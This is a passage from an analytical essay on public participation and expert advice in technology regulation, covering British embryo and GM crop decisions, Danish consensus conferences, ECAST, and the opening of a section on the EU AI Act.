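On 3 February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 to 128. Three weeks later the Lords voted 280 to 48 against setting up a joint committee first, then approved the regulations too. The authority licensed a clinic in Newcastle in March 2017 and approved the first patients in 2018, judging each case individually. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seven women had given birth to eight children. All eight were healthy at birth, and their levels of faulty mitochondrial DNA ranged from undetectable to 16 percent, well below what usually causes disease. The results are encouraging, but the children were very young, and it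 will take years to learn how they fare.

Critics argue that the dialogue's framing favoured approval. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis objects to the usual name, "mitochondrial replacement", because the embryologist moves the nucleus. People will probably worry less if they hear about replacing a cell's faulty batteries than if they hear about transferring a nucleus into another woman's egg. The sociologists Erica Haimes and Ken Taylor argue that the British debate almost ignored the women who provide the eggs and bear the physical risks of donation. The Department of Health held a later consultation in 2014 on the details of the draft regulations, after the government had already decided to proceed. Most respondents to that consultation were also opposed.

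The authority replies that people who answer an open questionnaire choose themselves, and organised opponents have a strong reason to take part, so the workshops and the survey are better guides to what the wider public thinks. This is a good answer to the claim that the authority ignored a majority. It does not answer the criticisms about the choice of words or the missing egg donors, because a representative group can still receive a slanted briefing. The dialogue probably had little influence on whether the law changed. Ministers already had the power to act and had shown interest in using it, and only clear public hostility would have made it hard for them to proceed. The safety reviews had more effect, because they delayed treatment until the evidence improved.

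### The pressure to extend the limit

For about 25 years, nobody could grow a human embryo long enough to break the 14-day limit. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* recounts that in 2016 a British and an American team reported growing embryos almost to the limit and then stopping. Scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it. Many want to study the following weeks, which might help explain miscarriage and birth defects.

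The first public exercise on extending the limit was held in 2023 on behalf of a consortium of scientists who study early human development. The organisers' press release, *Public support for extending the 14-day rule on human embryo research* (2023), reported that most of the 70 participants supported some extension or modification if strict regulation continued. In late 2024 the authority itself recommended an extension, to 28 days according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research and that others want more work done within the 14 days first, and he stressed that the decision was for Parliament (HFEA).

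The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethical questions in medicine and biology, carried out a larger review in 2025 and 2026. Wellcome, a medical research charity, paid for it. The review included community workshops for groups that rarely take part in medical research, and a citizens' summit of 110 people. Its public materials set out three approaches to the 14-day rule through nine fictional conversations, including one between a Christian father and daughter who disagree about embryo research (Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*). An oversight group that included embryo researchers, ethicists and a faith adviser supervised the exercise, and outside evaluators assessed it. Members of the oversight group asked for the report to include the views of people who wanted a lower limit, or none at all (minutes of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics'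 *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5*, 2026).

In June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics still said it aimed to give the government evidence, not to advocate a particular outcome. On 8 December it recommended a 30-day limit on embryo research. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Norah Fogarty of King's College London praised the effort to involve marginalised groups and people with experience of the treatments. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, pointed out that the public had learned of the likely benefits from scientists, who also stood to gain most from an extension. She recalled that scientists had made similar promises, which now look exaggerated, about cures from embryonic stem cells.

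Smajdor's objection is the most serious on the test of capture. The review's careful recruitment and mixed oversight group make it unlikely that anyone rigged the discussion, but neither would correct an overestimate of the benefits if participants had no other source to ask. A better design would have paid some sceptical scientists to challenge the forecasts in front of the panel. Some opponents would still not change their minds. The Bishop of Chelmsford told the Lords that the limit should stay at 14 days because individual identity matters to an embryo's moral status, a view that does not depend on how useful the research might be (Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments* (2026)).

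The limit remains 14 days. A minister told the Lords in June 2026 that the government had no time to reform the Act in the current parliamentary session, though it was considering its options.

### A regulator built for clinics

The authority has become less workable as the fertility business has changed. The HFEA's briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026), reports that IVF patients rose from about 6,000 in 1991 to more than 52,000 in 2023, and that patients now pay privately for 73 percent of treatment. The authority can't fine a clinic. It can suspend or remove a licence, but that may close the clinic and strand its patients, so the penalty is often too severe to use. Parliament has substantially revised the Act only once, in 2008. Treatment remains very safe by the authority's own figures, with incidents in fewer than 1 percent of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage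 or donation in 2024–25.

Robert Winston, a fertility doctor and Labour peer, told the Lords that the authority was no longer fit for purpose. He complained that it could not say how many frozen eggs led to births. He also said that inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although nothing they had praised had changed, and he blamed jealousy among inspectors with private practices. Winston is not a neutral witness to inspections of his own laboratory, but any regulator that recruits inspectors from a small profession risks this kind of conflict of interest. The Act's rule on lay members does not protect against this because it applies to the authority's board.

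An AI regulator could copy several parts of this design. Numerical limits are the easiest to enforce because outsiders can check them. If a law required police to delete passers-by's face images after a fixed number of days, an inspector with no training in AI could check the logs. A rule that the police must use the images "proportionately" would lead to an argument every time. But such a limit needs a good justification, and few uses of AI have a landmark as clear as the primitive streak. The regulator could also copy the licence for each project, which under Warnock's proposal required scientists to show that no other method would work. A welfare office would then have to show why it needed software to choose whom to investigate. The membership rule is just as easy to copy. The chair would come from outside the industry, and specialists would hold at least a third of the other seats but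 never a majority.

Other strengths depend on the field being small and physical. Britain has more than a hundred licensed fertility clinics and far fewer laboratories that study embryos. They need premises, trained embryologists and donated eggs, so the authority can find and visit them all. By contrast, anyone with a computer can copy and run many AI systems. The authority already faces a mild version of this problem with companies that arrange fertility treatment online, which fall outside its powers because the Act licenses physical premises. When one of them, Apricity, closed suddenly in December 2024, the government could only advise its patients to complain to trading standards.

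The 14-day limit also had the advantage of restricting something nobody could yet do. Governments might likewise find it easier to agree on a limit for AI systems before any developer can reach it, but they should expect the same pressure to move the limit once a developer can.

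## Danish consensus conferences since 1987

The Danish Parliament created the Danish Board of Technology, which opened in 1986, to advise it on technology and start public debate on the subject. By the early 2000s the board had about 12 staff and an annual grant of 13 million kroner ($1.7 million), according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*. It used many methods but became famous abroad for the consensus conference. It held 22 of these between 1987 and 2002, on subjects from fishing to electronic surveillance.

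### How a conference worked

The Board looked for a disputed subject that Parliament would soon have to deal with. Sclove explains that the subject had to be broader than the toxicity of one chemical and narrower than a national environmental strategy. The Board then appointed a steering committee, which might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group.

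The Board recruited the lay panel by advertising in newspapers or writing to between 1,000 and 2,000 randomly chosen people. Usually 100 to 200 people volunteered, each sending a one-page letter about themselves and their reasons for taking part. From these the Board chose 14 or 15 people of different ages, occupations and regions, leaving out anyone who already knew the subject well. Panels included refuse collectors and homemakers as well as graduates. They did not mirror the population, though, because every member had volunteered to spend two weekends and several more days on a subject such as road pricing.

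At the first weekend, the panel discussed a background paper that the Danish Board of Technology had commissioned and the steering committee had checked, and began drafting questions. At the second, it settled the questions, which set the conference's agenda. *Consensus Conference*, the Board's own description of the method, states that the panel also helped to choose the experts, whereas Sclove writes that the Board chose them to fit the questions. Either way, the panel had more control over the framing than participants have in most such exercises, although it drafted its questions after reading someone else's summary of the issue.

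The public hearing took place in the Parliament building and lasted three days, or four according to Sclove. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts, who could include ethicists, union officials and environmental campaigners as well as scientists, answered the panel's questions in short talks. The next morning the panel cross-examined them, and the audience could join in. The panel then wrote its report. On the last day the experts could correct factual errors in the report but could not change the panel's opinions. The panel presented the report, usually 15 to 30 pages long, to the press, and the Board sent it to members of Parliament. No law obliged Parliament or the parties to respond, but *Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek, 2006) describes a general expectation that they would.

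The conferences were cheap. The Board spent about $570,000 a year, roughly a third of its budget, on all its assessments, including one or two consensus conferences. Excluding overheads, a year of these assessments cost about as much as one of the cheaper studies by the American Office of Technology Assessment.

### The laws that supporters credit to the panels

Sclove credits the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing Parliament's decisions to keep genetically modified animals out of a national research programme, limit genetic screening by employers and insurers, and ban the irradiation of all foods except dry spices. Goodin and Dryzek repeat the list in the same words, but add that nobody can prove the conferences were decisive.

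The best evidence that a conference influenced Parliament concerns the use of gene technology on animals. The Board timed its first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, to coincide with a parliamentary debate in 1987. According to *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (Levidow, 2007), Parliament accepted a key recommendation of the panel when it voted to exclude animals from the gene technology programme for 1987–90. The advice was specific and arrived while MPs could still act on it, so it probably had some effect. But Parliament was already cautious. In 1986 a "green" majority had forbidden the release of genetically modified organisms without sufficient knowledge of the ecological consequences, which amounted to a ban for several years. Levidow had not read the panel's report and relied on other accounts, including one by Lars Klüver of the Board.

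The claim about food irradiation looks much weaker. The conference took place on 22–24 May 1989, and the UK Parliament's *Food irradiation*, which lists national approvals from June 1989, shows that Denmark allowed irradiation only for spices and herbs. Danish MPs may have changed the rules within a few weeks, but more likely Denmark already allowed very little and the panel's report helped keep it that way. Sclove reports what the Danish Parliament did but not what the panel recommended, so it is uncertain whether the two even matched.

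The sources disagree about the law on genetic screening. The Board describes a ban on gene tests for employment and insurance, Sclove describes limits on them, and Heierbacher describes a 1992 ban on compulsory blood tests for job applicants, which came about "partly due to the consensus conference". Heierbacher had interviewed one of the Board's project managers, and Sclove had help from Klüver, so these accounts are hardly independent. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, reject the common claim that the conferences regularly shaped legislation, writing that it is very hard to find a recommendation that went directly into public policy.

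The indirect effects may have been larger. From 1987 to 1990 the Board and the Danish Adult Education Association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology. Levidow argues that this debate, in which environmental groups were very active, pushed Danish regulators to consider how genetically modified crops would affect herbicide use and farming as a whole, while most EU governments took the crops' benefits for granted. Companies also paid attention. In 1992 a panel deplored designing animals to withstand factory farming but endorsed genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology company, then reconsidered its research plans and aimed to concentrate on work the public was more likely to accept, such as using animals to produce drugs for severe human illnesses.

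### What members of Parliament thought

*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) combined a postal survey of Danish MPs, in-depth interviews with some of them and a representative poll of the public. Sclove reports that the interviewed MPs generally appreciated the conferences, and that several eagerly pulled the reports from their office shelves. Polling in 1995 found that about 35 percent of Danes were acquainted with the method.

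Heierbacher gives less favorable figures from an unnamed European study of Danish MPs, possibly Joss's. Three-quarters of MPs knew about the conferences, and about half of those had attended one. Only 13 percent of the MPs who knew about them thought they sometimes led to parliamentary discussions, debates or initiatives such as laws. That is about one MP in ten, even though a debate was enough to count. The conferences may still have influenced MPs through newspapers and voters without the MPs noticing, but the figures make regular influence on legislation seem unlikely.

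Timing was part of the problem. According to Heierbacher, some of the Board's reports appeared years before Parliament took up the subject, and others a few months after it had decided. Parliament also rarely asked for the studies, and MPs seldom came to meetings about them. MPs made more use of the public hearings with experts that the Board began offering in 1995, which lasted a day or less and took one or two months to arrange. They probably valued these hearings because they had asked for them.

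### Agreement and dissent

The public questioning was good at exposing value judgments. *Experts on public trial* (Blok 2007) examines a 2003 conference on environmental economics, a field that puts prices on things like clean air. The lay panel's questions forced the economists to justify the values behind their calculations. The 1992 panel on animals kept moral and factual objections separate. It feared that patents would encourage people to treat animals, and perhaps eventually other people, as mere objects, but it saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping genetically engineered cows in fenced fields.

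The writing of the report is more open to criticism. The Board says the panel "strives to find unanimous formulations". *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation, explains that participants are supposed to reach agreement through deliberation, not bargaining or majority vote. *Participation Beyond Consensus?* (2017), which draws on direct involvement in such exercises, argues that this appeal to consensus makes disagreement seem illegitimate. A tired panel of fifteen that has to agree by the next morning can do so by choosing vaguer words, and an MP who reads the report can't tell how many members objected, if any.

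Horst and Irwin call this danger "false consensus", but they do not conclude that every search for agreement is suspect. They trace the Danish faith in consensus to N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest and politician who believed that ordinary people could find the common good by talking together and understood practical life better than scholars did. In their view, the conferences mattered mainly because they put this national ideal into practice, so judging them only by the laws they changed is a mistake.

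Defenders reply that the method leaves room for dissent, since the panel can list the points on which it could not agree. Some also think the effort to agree improves the discussion. Levidow cites Patrick Hamlett's argument that people who want a common position must offer reasons others can accept, while interest groups can simply bargain. Levidow objects that seeking agreement may restrict a panel to the problems its members share. The Board could have met much of this criticism by publishing how many members supported each recommendation. The Warnock committee published its dissents, and Parliament still adopted its main proposals.

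The Danish Council of Ethics, an expert committee founded in 1987, was also supposed to give advice by consensus. Horst and Irwin report that its members often failed to agree, and that politicians usually disregarded its advice even when members agreed.

Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, responds to the wider complaint that lay panels achieve nothing. He argues that critics should not hold them to a higher standard than independent expert advice, which seldom has a visible effect on decisions. He would instead ask whether politicians and the public took up a panel's ideas. Holding both to the same standard is fair, but people can discuss a report widely without it changing any policy.

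### Why copies had less effect

Organisers have used the Danish method in at least 16 other countries. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States, and found that the potential of these panels differs greatly between political systems. The Danish organiser was a public body with a regular route to Parliament. In the United States, universities and non-profit groups ran the conferences, and usually no public authority had promised to listen. Congress mentioned consensus conferences in a 2003 law on nanotechnology, but only as one way for an agency to consider ethical and social concerns.

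The French Parliament's technology assessment office held a citizens' conference on genetically modified food in June 1998. French governments had long left such decisions to a political and engineering elite, and the office ran the conference in much the same spirit. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares the French conference with a Swiss one on electricity held a month earlier, and concludes that how democratic a conference is depends heavily on how its organisers first frame the issue.

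Hennen reports similar results from a comparison of 16 participatory assessments in Europe. Politicians and the public paid more attention when the organiser had a defined advisory role and political institutions had made some commitment to the process. Projects that academics started on their own initiative had little effect. Few people listened to an assessment once interest groups had taken firm positions and a decision was close. This suggests that the Board sometimes reduced its own influence by preferring disputed subjects on Parliament's agenda.

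Horst and Irwin put more weight on culture, arguing that foreign organisers borrowed the conference without the Danish habits of compromise and respect for lay knowledge. The two explanations are compatible, but a government can give a panel an official role much more easily than it can change a national culture.

A conference copied from the Danish model could still change a public debate. Goodin and Dryzek describe a 1999 Australian conference on genetically modified food that attracted wide media coverage and came up in later legislative debates. A representative of Monsanto, the leading seller of the crops, treated the lay panel as people who needed instruction and reassurance. The panel reacted with such hostility that he gave up his reserved seat and watched from the balcony when it delivered its report. Monsanto changed its communications strategy, even though the panel had recommended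 caution rather than a ban.

### A distributed American version

After Congress closed its technology assessment office, nobody in the federal government had the job of organising lay panels. In 2010 Sclove helped to launch a network to run them from outside government, called Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST). ECAST's *Technology Assessment and Public Participation* lists the network's founders as a policy centre at Arizona State University, the Museum of Science in Boston, the Woodrow Wilson Center's science and technology programme, the Loka Institute, which Sclove founded, and a group called Science Cheerleader.

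ECAST typically holds larger meetings in several cities, whereas the Danish Board brought one small panel to the capital. Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments*, count 40 deliberations in 18 cities, with about 2,100 participants. The network frames the problem, holds the citizen deliberations, and then helps decision-makers use the results. Its sponsors have included federal agencies, the Charles Koch Foundation and the Internet Society.

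ECAST's first independent project, in 2014, was for NASA. At two sites, 186 people discussed the agency's Asteroid Initiative, including how to defend the planet from asteroids. Kaplan and colleagues, who belong to the network, credit the project with opening the way to work for the Department of Energy and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). This shows that other agencies saw some use in the method, but it is much weaker evidence than a change in NASA's own plans would be. NOAA paid for deliberations on climate resilience with 489 people at eight sites, then for a second project with 28 planned, which is a better sign that a sponsor was satisfied.

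ECAST's work depends heavily on its sponsors. It had designed and scheduled deliberations on nuclear waste in five places for the Department of Energy when a new presidential administration took office and the project was cancelled. A network without a permanent grant can survive such a loss by finding other clients, but it cannot make an agency listen to advice on a subject the agency has dropped.

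*An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (Verma, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by an ECAST researcher from Arizona State, describes a recent use of participatory assessment in focus groups on fusion power. It criticises organisers for seldom asking the developers of fusion plants to state their own values. The Danish panels could at least do this by cross-examining developers in public.

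### The end of state funding in Denmark

In his New Year's speech of 2002, the new Danish prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked a "tyranny of experts" that he thought was stifling popular debate. Three weeks later his government published a list of expert committees to close. The list included the Danish Board, although the Board was best known for giving lay people a say. Horst and Irwin explain that Danish distrust of elites can extend to experts in public deliberation. Party politics may also have contributed, since Heierbacher found that conservatives supported the Board less than liberals did.

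The Board survived in 2002 with a smaller budget. It held a consensus conference in 2005 as part of a European project that others paid for, and by 2010 it had no plans for another. It also helped organise much larger international discussions. On one day in September 2009, some 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed global warming, and in 2012 people in 25 countries held a similar discussion on biodiversity.

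In 2012, after the state withdrew its regular funding, the Danish Board of Technology became an independent foundation. It now has to find a sponsor for each project, and it has lost the standing link to Parliament that set the Danish conferences apart from most of those modelled on them. Participedia, an online database of participatory exercises, classes the foundation as a non-governmental organisation. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network now lists Denmark only as an associate member, while Britain, France and Germany are full members.

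## Britain's GM crops decision: an expert review and a public debate side by side

Between 2002 and 2004 the British government asked both experts and the public whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Ministers commissioned a review of the science, a study of costs and benefits, and a national public debate. Results from large field trials of the crops came out at about the same time. Because all this advice went to the same ministers for the same decision, it is easier than in most cases to see what each kind added.

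The herbicide-tolerant crops carried an added gene that let them survive a powerful weedkiller, so a farmer could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, was concerned about the effect on farmland wildlife, and in 1998 ministers agreed to trials on working farms. Campaigners attacked some of the trial sites. Many people had also stopped trusting official assurances about food after the BSE ("mad cow") crisis of the 1990s.

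In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body with members from several interest groups, recommended a public debate on GM crops. It advised that policy should "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view which exist" (quoted in Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005, *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*). Rowe and colleagues were the debate's official evaluators, and worked unpaid because the organisers had no money for an evaluation.

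### How each strand worked

David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, led the science review, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard. His panel examined research from around the world and published its first report in July 2003 and a second in 2004.

The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit carried out the economic study, which looked 10 to 15 years ahead. It built five scenarios by varying how far the public accepted GM food and how strictly the government regulated it. The study made no recommendations. In a talk about the work (Coates 2003, in *Field Work*), the team leader admitted that the team had covered too few points of view in its first outline, had consulted some important groups late, and had not realised at first that its own work would affect people's trust in the government.

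In the field trials, researchers compared how GM and conventional varieties of beet, maize and oilseed rape affected weeds and wildlife. They took their last measurements around September 2002 and published the results for the spring-sown crops in October 2003, after outside scientists had reviewed them. Researchers at SCRI, a Scottish crop institute, called the trials the most comprehensive study of cropped land anywhere.

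The public debate, called *GM Nation?*, had an independent steering board chaired by Malcolm Grant, who also chaired the biotechnology commission. Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reports that eleven advisers called the original budget of £250,000 "derisory". The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* gives the final budget as £500,000.

In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops, each with 16 to 20 people. Eight of the workshops were for members of the public who had not been active in the GM argument. The organisers used what they heard to write the debate's questions. The main debate ran for six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003, and had two very different parts.

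Anyone could join the open part. Six large meetings drew about 1,000 people, councils and other organisations hosted about 40 more, and local groups ran over 600. The organisers estimated that 20,000 people attended in all, so the debate cost £25 per attendee, a small fraction of what the American forum of 2008 spent per person. About 36,500 people filled in a form, on paper or online, with thirteen statements to agree or disagree with and two open questions.

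For the other part, the organisers recruited 77 people of varied backgrounds who had little previous involvement in the subject. They wanted to know whether people who had not come forward would think differently from those who had. The recruits met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into GM crops and keeping diaries, and then met again. They filled in the same form at the start and at the second meeting. Participants in both parts did not have to agree on a recommendation, unlike members of a Danish panel.

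### What the experts and the public said

Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, summarised the expert findings for MPs in March 2004 (Hansard, 2004). The science review found no scientific case for either ruling out or approving all GM crops. It found no verifiable harm from seven years of people and animals eating GM products, and judged that the existing crops were very unlikely to invade the countryside or poison wildlife. It considered their effect on farmland wildlife the most important environmental issue. The economic study concluded that the crops could save farmers some money and effort, but that the country would gain little in the short term because few of them suited British conditions and shoppers did not want GM food.

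The steering board reported that people were generally uneasy, saw little reason to commercialise the crops early, and mistrusted both the government and multinational companies. So none of the three commissioned reports gave ministers a strong reason to hurry.

Some concerns appeared only in the debate. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), a page from a campaign group, reproduces the official analysis of the forms. It shows that 93 percent agreed that profit drove GM technology more than the public interest did, 85 percent agreed that the crops would mainly benefit producers, and 87 percent were not confident that anyone was regulating the crops carefully. The economic study considered public attitudes mainly for their effect on sales, so a company's motives or its power over farmers would have mattered to the study only if they changed what people bought.

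The trials gave ministers evidence that public meetings could not. They showed that GM crops as a group were neither better nor worse for wildlife than other crops. Beckett told MPs that both the best and the worst results came from conventional crops. In the public debate, 91 percent of people who returned forms agreed that GM crops might harm the environment, but this could not help a minister choose between GM maize and GM beet.

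The researchers compared GM crops with conventional crops that farmers also sprayed, which was a narrower question than many participants were asking. Many people wrote on their forms that they wanted organic or other sustainable farming, and for them a GM crop that did slightly less damage than ordinary maize was still the wrong choice. The choice of comparison was partly a value judgment, made years before the public debate began.

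### Who filled in the forms

Of the people who filled in the forms, 54 percent said that nobody should ever grow GM crops in Britain, and only 2 percent accepted them whatever the circumstances. But, as with the open questionnaire on mitochondrial donation, people chose whether to reply, and opponents were keener to do so.

The evaluators tested this by putting the debate's statements to a representative sample of 1,363 people. The polling company MORI interviewed them at home just after the debate ended. MORI's *GM Food* reports the results, and the table shows some of them beside the answers from the forms.

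| Statement | Agreed on the debate's forms | Agreed in MORI's survey |
|---|---|---|
| We don't know enough about the long-term health effects | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers, for example with cheaper food | 14% | 45% |
| GM crops could benefit the environment, for example by needing fewer chemicals | 14% | 44% |

The forms were a fairly good guide to how many people worried about risks but a very bad one to how many saw possible benefits. In the survey, 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither. A person who dislikes the risks but sees some benefits has little reason to spend an evening in a village hall, so the forms mostly missed people with mixed feelings, who were the largest group.

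Differences in response rates can strongly skew the results. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults and 3,600 of them oppose GM food, the same share as in the survey. If one opponent in 100 returns a form, but only one in 1,000 of everyone else, there will be 36 forms from opponents and about six from the other 6,400 people, so opponents will make up about 85 percent of the replies. Repeating the exercise in 100 towns would produce over 4,000 forms, but the figure would still be about 85 percent, because a larger sample reduces chance errors without changing who tends to reply. Selection by lottery, which Snohomish County used for its 2026 assembly on government AI, greatly reduces this problem, though people can still refuse the invitation.

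The steering board had looked for bias and found little, but its checks could not have found this kind because everyone they covered had chosen to fill in a form. The board had compared people who had attended meetings with people who had not, and people previously involved in the subject with newcomers.

The industry's accusation was stronger. McCarthy reports that the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented the GM companies, claimed campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 percent of the forms. Grant rejected the claim. The council relied on cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, but people can answer similarly without anyone organising them. The board read 200 randomly chosen written answers and found only three with identical text. This check would not detect a group that urged its members to take part, but any group was entitled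 to do that in an open exercise, including the companies, though they had far fewer sympathisers to call on.

Opponents dominated many meetings, and participants complained to the evaluators that this left them without a proper debate. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) confirmed that the feedback forms did not fully represent the public. This was a weakness of the design, not evidence of capture, but it meant the better-organised side could sway the result.

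### The 77 people who met twice

The small groups gave a more useful picture. Their members generally had no fixed position at the start and were less certain than the people at the open meetings. The main difference was how permanent they thought a limit should be. The small groups also did not want early commercialisation, but they favoured delay, whereas just over half of the people who returned forms rejected GM crops for good.

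The 77 participants' views hardened over the two weeks. They became more convinced of some medical benefits but more worried about the risks, and ended up almost totally uncertain about the long-term effects on health. The steering board therefore reported that people's attitudes harden as they learn more about GM, whereas officials often assume that opposition comes from ignorance. But 77 people are too few to support a general rule, and some may have changed their views because of the particular material they read or the people they met.

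MORI's surveys show that the wider public moved in the other direction over the same months. Opposition to GM food fell from 56 percent in February 2003 to 46 percent in June and 36 percent by late summer. Support stayed at 13 or 14 percent, so more people neither supported nor opposed it. The two findings are compatible because members of the small groups had studied the subject and most of the public had not, but the board could not treat the groups' views as representative of the country.

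Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* describes a way to keep people's interest in a topic from affecting whether they come to a public debate about it. Townsend and colleagues recruited people for a study without telling them that it was about GM food, and more of them than expected were willing to taste it and buy it. Organisers of a public debate could recruit small groups in the same way.

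### A debate without its evidence

Under the original plan, members of the public would raise questions, experts would answer them, and people would then debate the answers. The timetable made this impossible. The Strategy Unit published its study on 11 July, a week before the debate ended. The science review also reported in July, and the trial results came out three months later. People at the first meetings in June had none of these reports.

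In November 2003 the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Conduct of the GM public debate* called the debate innovative but blamed the government for the debate's failures. The committee found that the government had provided too little money and set an "absurdly tight deadline", so the debate mainly reached people who already held views on GM. It also found that the debate had not informed the public, in part because the expert evidence arrived late or after the debate had ended. GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003) reproduces a news report on the committee's findings.

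The evaluators agreed that the work was rushed. The steering board had ten weeks to produce its report, and they found its analysis "methodologically worrying". They also criticised the board for settling its final list of aims only after the workshops had begun. Several of the aims, such as being "innovative", were impossible to measure. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* reports that the evaluators also said the government's own statements around that time could have made people doubt that the debate mattered.

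The debate did badly on two tests of workability, time and evidence, and its sponsor was partly to blame. A year's delay would have done little harm, since the economic study found hardly any immediate benefit from the crops.

### The decision, crop by crop

The Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), the standing expert body on GM organisms, assessed the trial results. In January 2004 it advised that growing the GM beet and GM spring oilseed rape as in the trials would harm farmland weeds, on which other wildlife depends (Times Higher Education, *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial*, 2004). ACRE had no such objection to the maize. Beckett announced the decision on 9 March.

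- **Beet:** Britain would oppose commercial growing anywhere in the European Union under the weedkiller regime used in the trials.
- **Spring oilseed rape:** the same.
- **Maize:** Britain agreed in principle, on two conditions. Farmers would have to manage the crop as in the trials, or in some other way that did no more harm. The company would also have to monitor weedkiller use on conventional maize and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew its European consent after October 2006.
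- **Winter oilseed rape:** no decision, because the results were not yet available.

The approval for maize rested on the weakest comparison. Farmers in the trials had sprayed most of the conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller the EU was about to phase out. Atrazine kills so many weeds that almost any alternative looks less harmful to wildlife. Four days before the announcement, Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison invalid and asked for new trials, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). Beckett replied that other scientists had reanalysed the results in the journal *Nature* and that GM maize still had an advantage. Peter Ainsworth, the committee's chairman, objected that only four half-fields had gone without this type of weedkiller. Beckett said the analysis covered about 26 fields under various kinds of management. The reanalysis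 made the finding more credible, but a new trial would have been the obvious way to settle the matter.

Only the trials distinguished beet from maize, and ACRE would very probably have given the same advice without the public debate. The debate's message about early commercialisation counted against the maize, but Beckett approved the crop anyway. An opposition MP quoted leaked Cabinet committee minutes that said the public was "unlikely to be receptive". When MPs asked what the debate had been for, Beckett replied that it had been meant to explore the range of people's concerns and had never been a referendum.

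She was right about what the commission had proposed. But Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, point out that the government had promised to take the public's views into account as well as expert advice. European law made this promise hard to keep. EU governments decided together which crops to allow, and they assessed each one for risks to health and the environment. A minister could oppose a crop by citing a finding about weeds, but not by citing distrust of the company that sold it or a belief that the profits would go to the wrong people. The public's strongest objections therefore could not be considered under the procedure.

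Some of what Beckett announced matched the debate's findings. She promised a statutory code to keep GM and other crops apart, consultation on compensation for farmers if GM plants contaminated their crops, and guidance for areas that wanted to be GM-free. On the forms, 95 percent had agreed that contamination was a risk. However, the biotechnology commission had also advised on separation, and farmers and organic growers had been pressing for protection, so the debate was at most one of several causes.

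The evaluators judged that the public debate had a minor influence on policy, but Taylor-Gooby writes that the views people expressed appeared to help turn the government from the course it had first preferred. This could be true of the crop decisions only if ministers had been ready to approve beet and oilseed rape against ACRE's advice, and there is no sign that they were. The debate more plausibly made ministers more careful about the conditions for maize.

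### What happened to the crops

British farmers never grew the maize commercially. On 31 March 2004, three weeks after the announcement, Bayer CropScience withdrew it, saying that the government's constraints had made it "economically non viable", according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004). No other company had permission to grow GM maize in Britain. Bayer had an interest in blaming regulation, but weak demand, which the economic study had predicted, would have hurt it under any rules. In early 2005 the government closed the biotechnology commission, saying that nobody was about to grow GM crops commercially.

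The public's reluctance to buy GM food probably did more than the debate to keep the crops out. British farmers ended up growing no GM crops, as most of the forms had asked, so it is easy to overestimate the debate's influence from the outcome.

England has since relaxed its law on a related technology, gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without leaving in genes from another species. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 takes gene-edited plants out of the GM rules if the same changes could have come about through traditional breeding. The system for plants took effect in November 2025, and ACRE advises ministers on whether a plant qualifies. Scotland and Wales still apply the GM rules to growing such plants.

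The government had held an open consultation on the change in 2021, and most of the individuals who responded wanted to keep the plants under the GM rules. As in 2003, the people who replied had chosen to take part, so their views were poor evidence of public opinion. The Food Standards Agency has since surveyed people on how safe and acceptable they consider "precision bred" food. This measures opinion better, but respondents have no chance to hear evidence or discuss it.

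## The European Union's AI rules: expert drafting, prohibitions and industry influence

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves more room for objections of principle than the European rules on GM crops did. It bans some uses of AI outright, however accurate the software is. It sets conditions for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and decisions on welfare benefits, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots.

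Experts have advised the EU at three stages. An ethics group wrote guidelines in 2018 and 2019, before there was a law. Thirteen independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models in 2024 and 2025. Since June 2026, a scientific panel has helped enforce the rules. Companies had seats on the ethics group and met separately with the code's drafters, but they have no seats on the scientific panel.

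### The ethics group and its red lines

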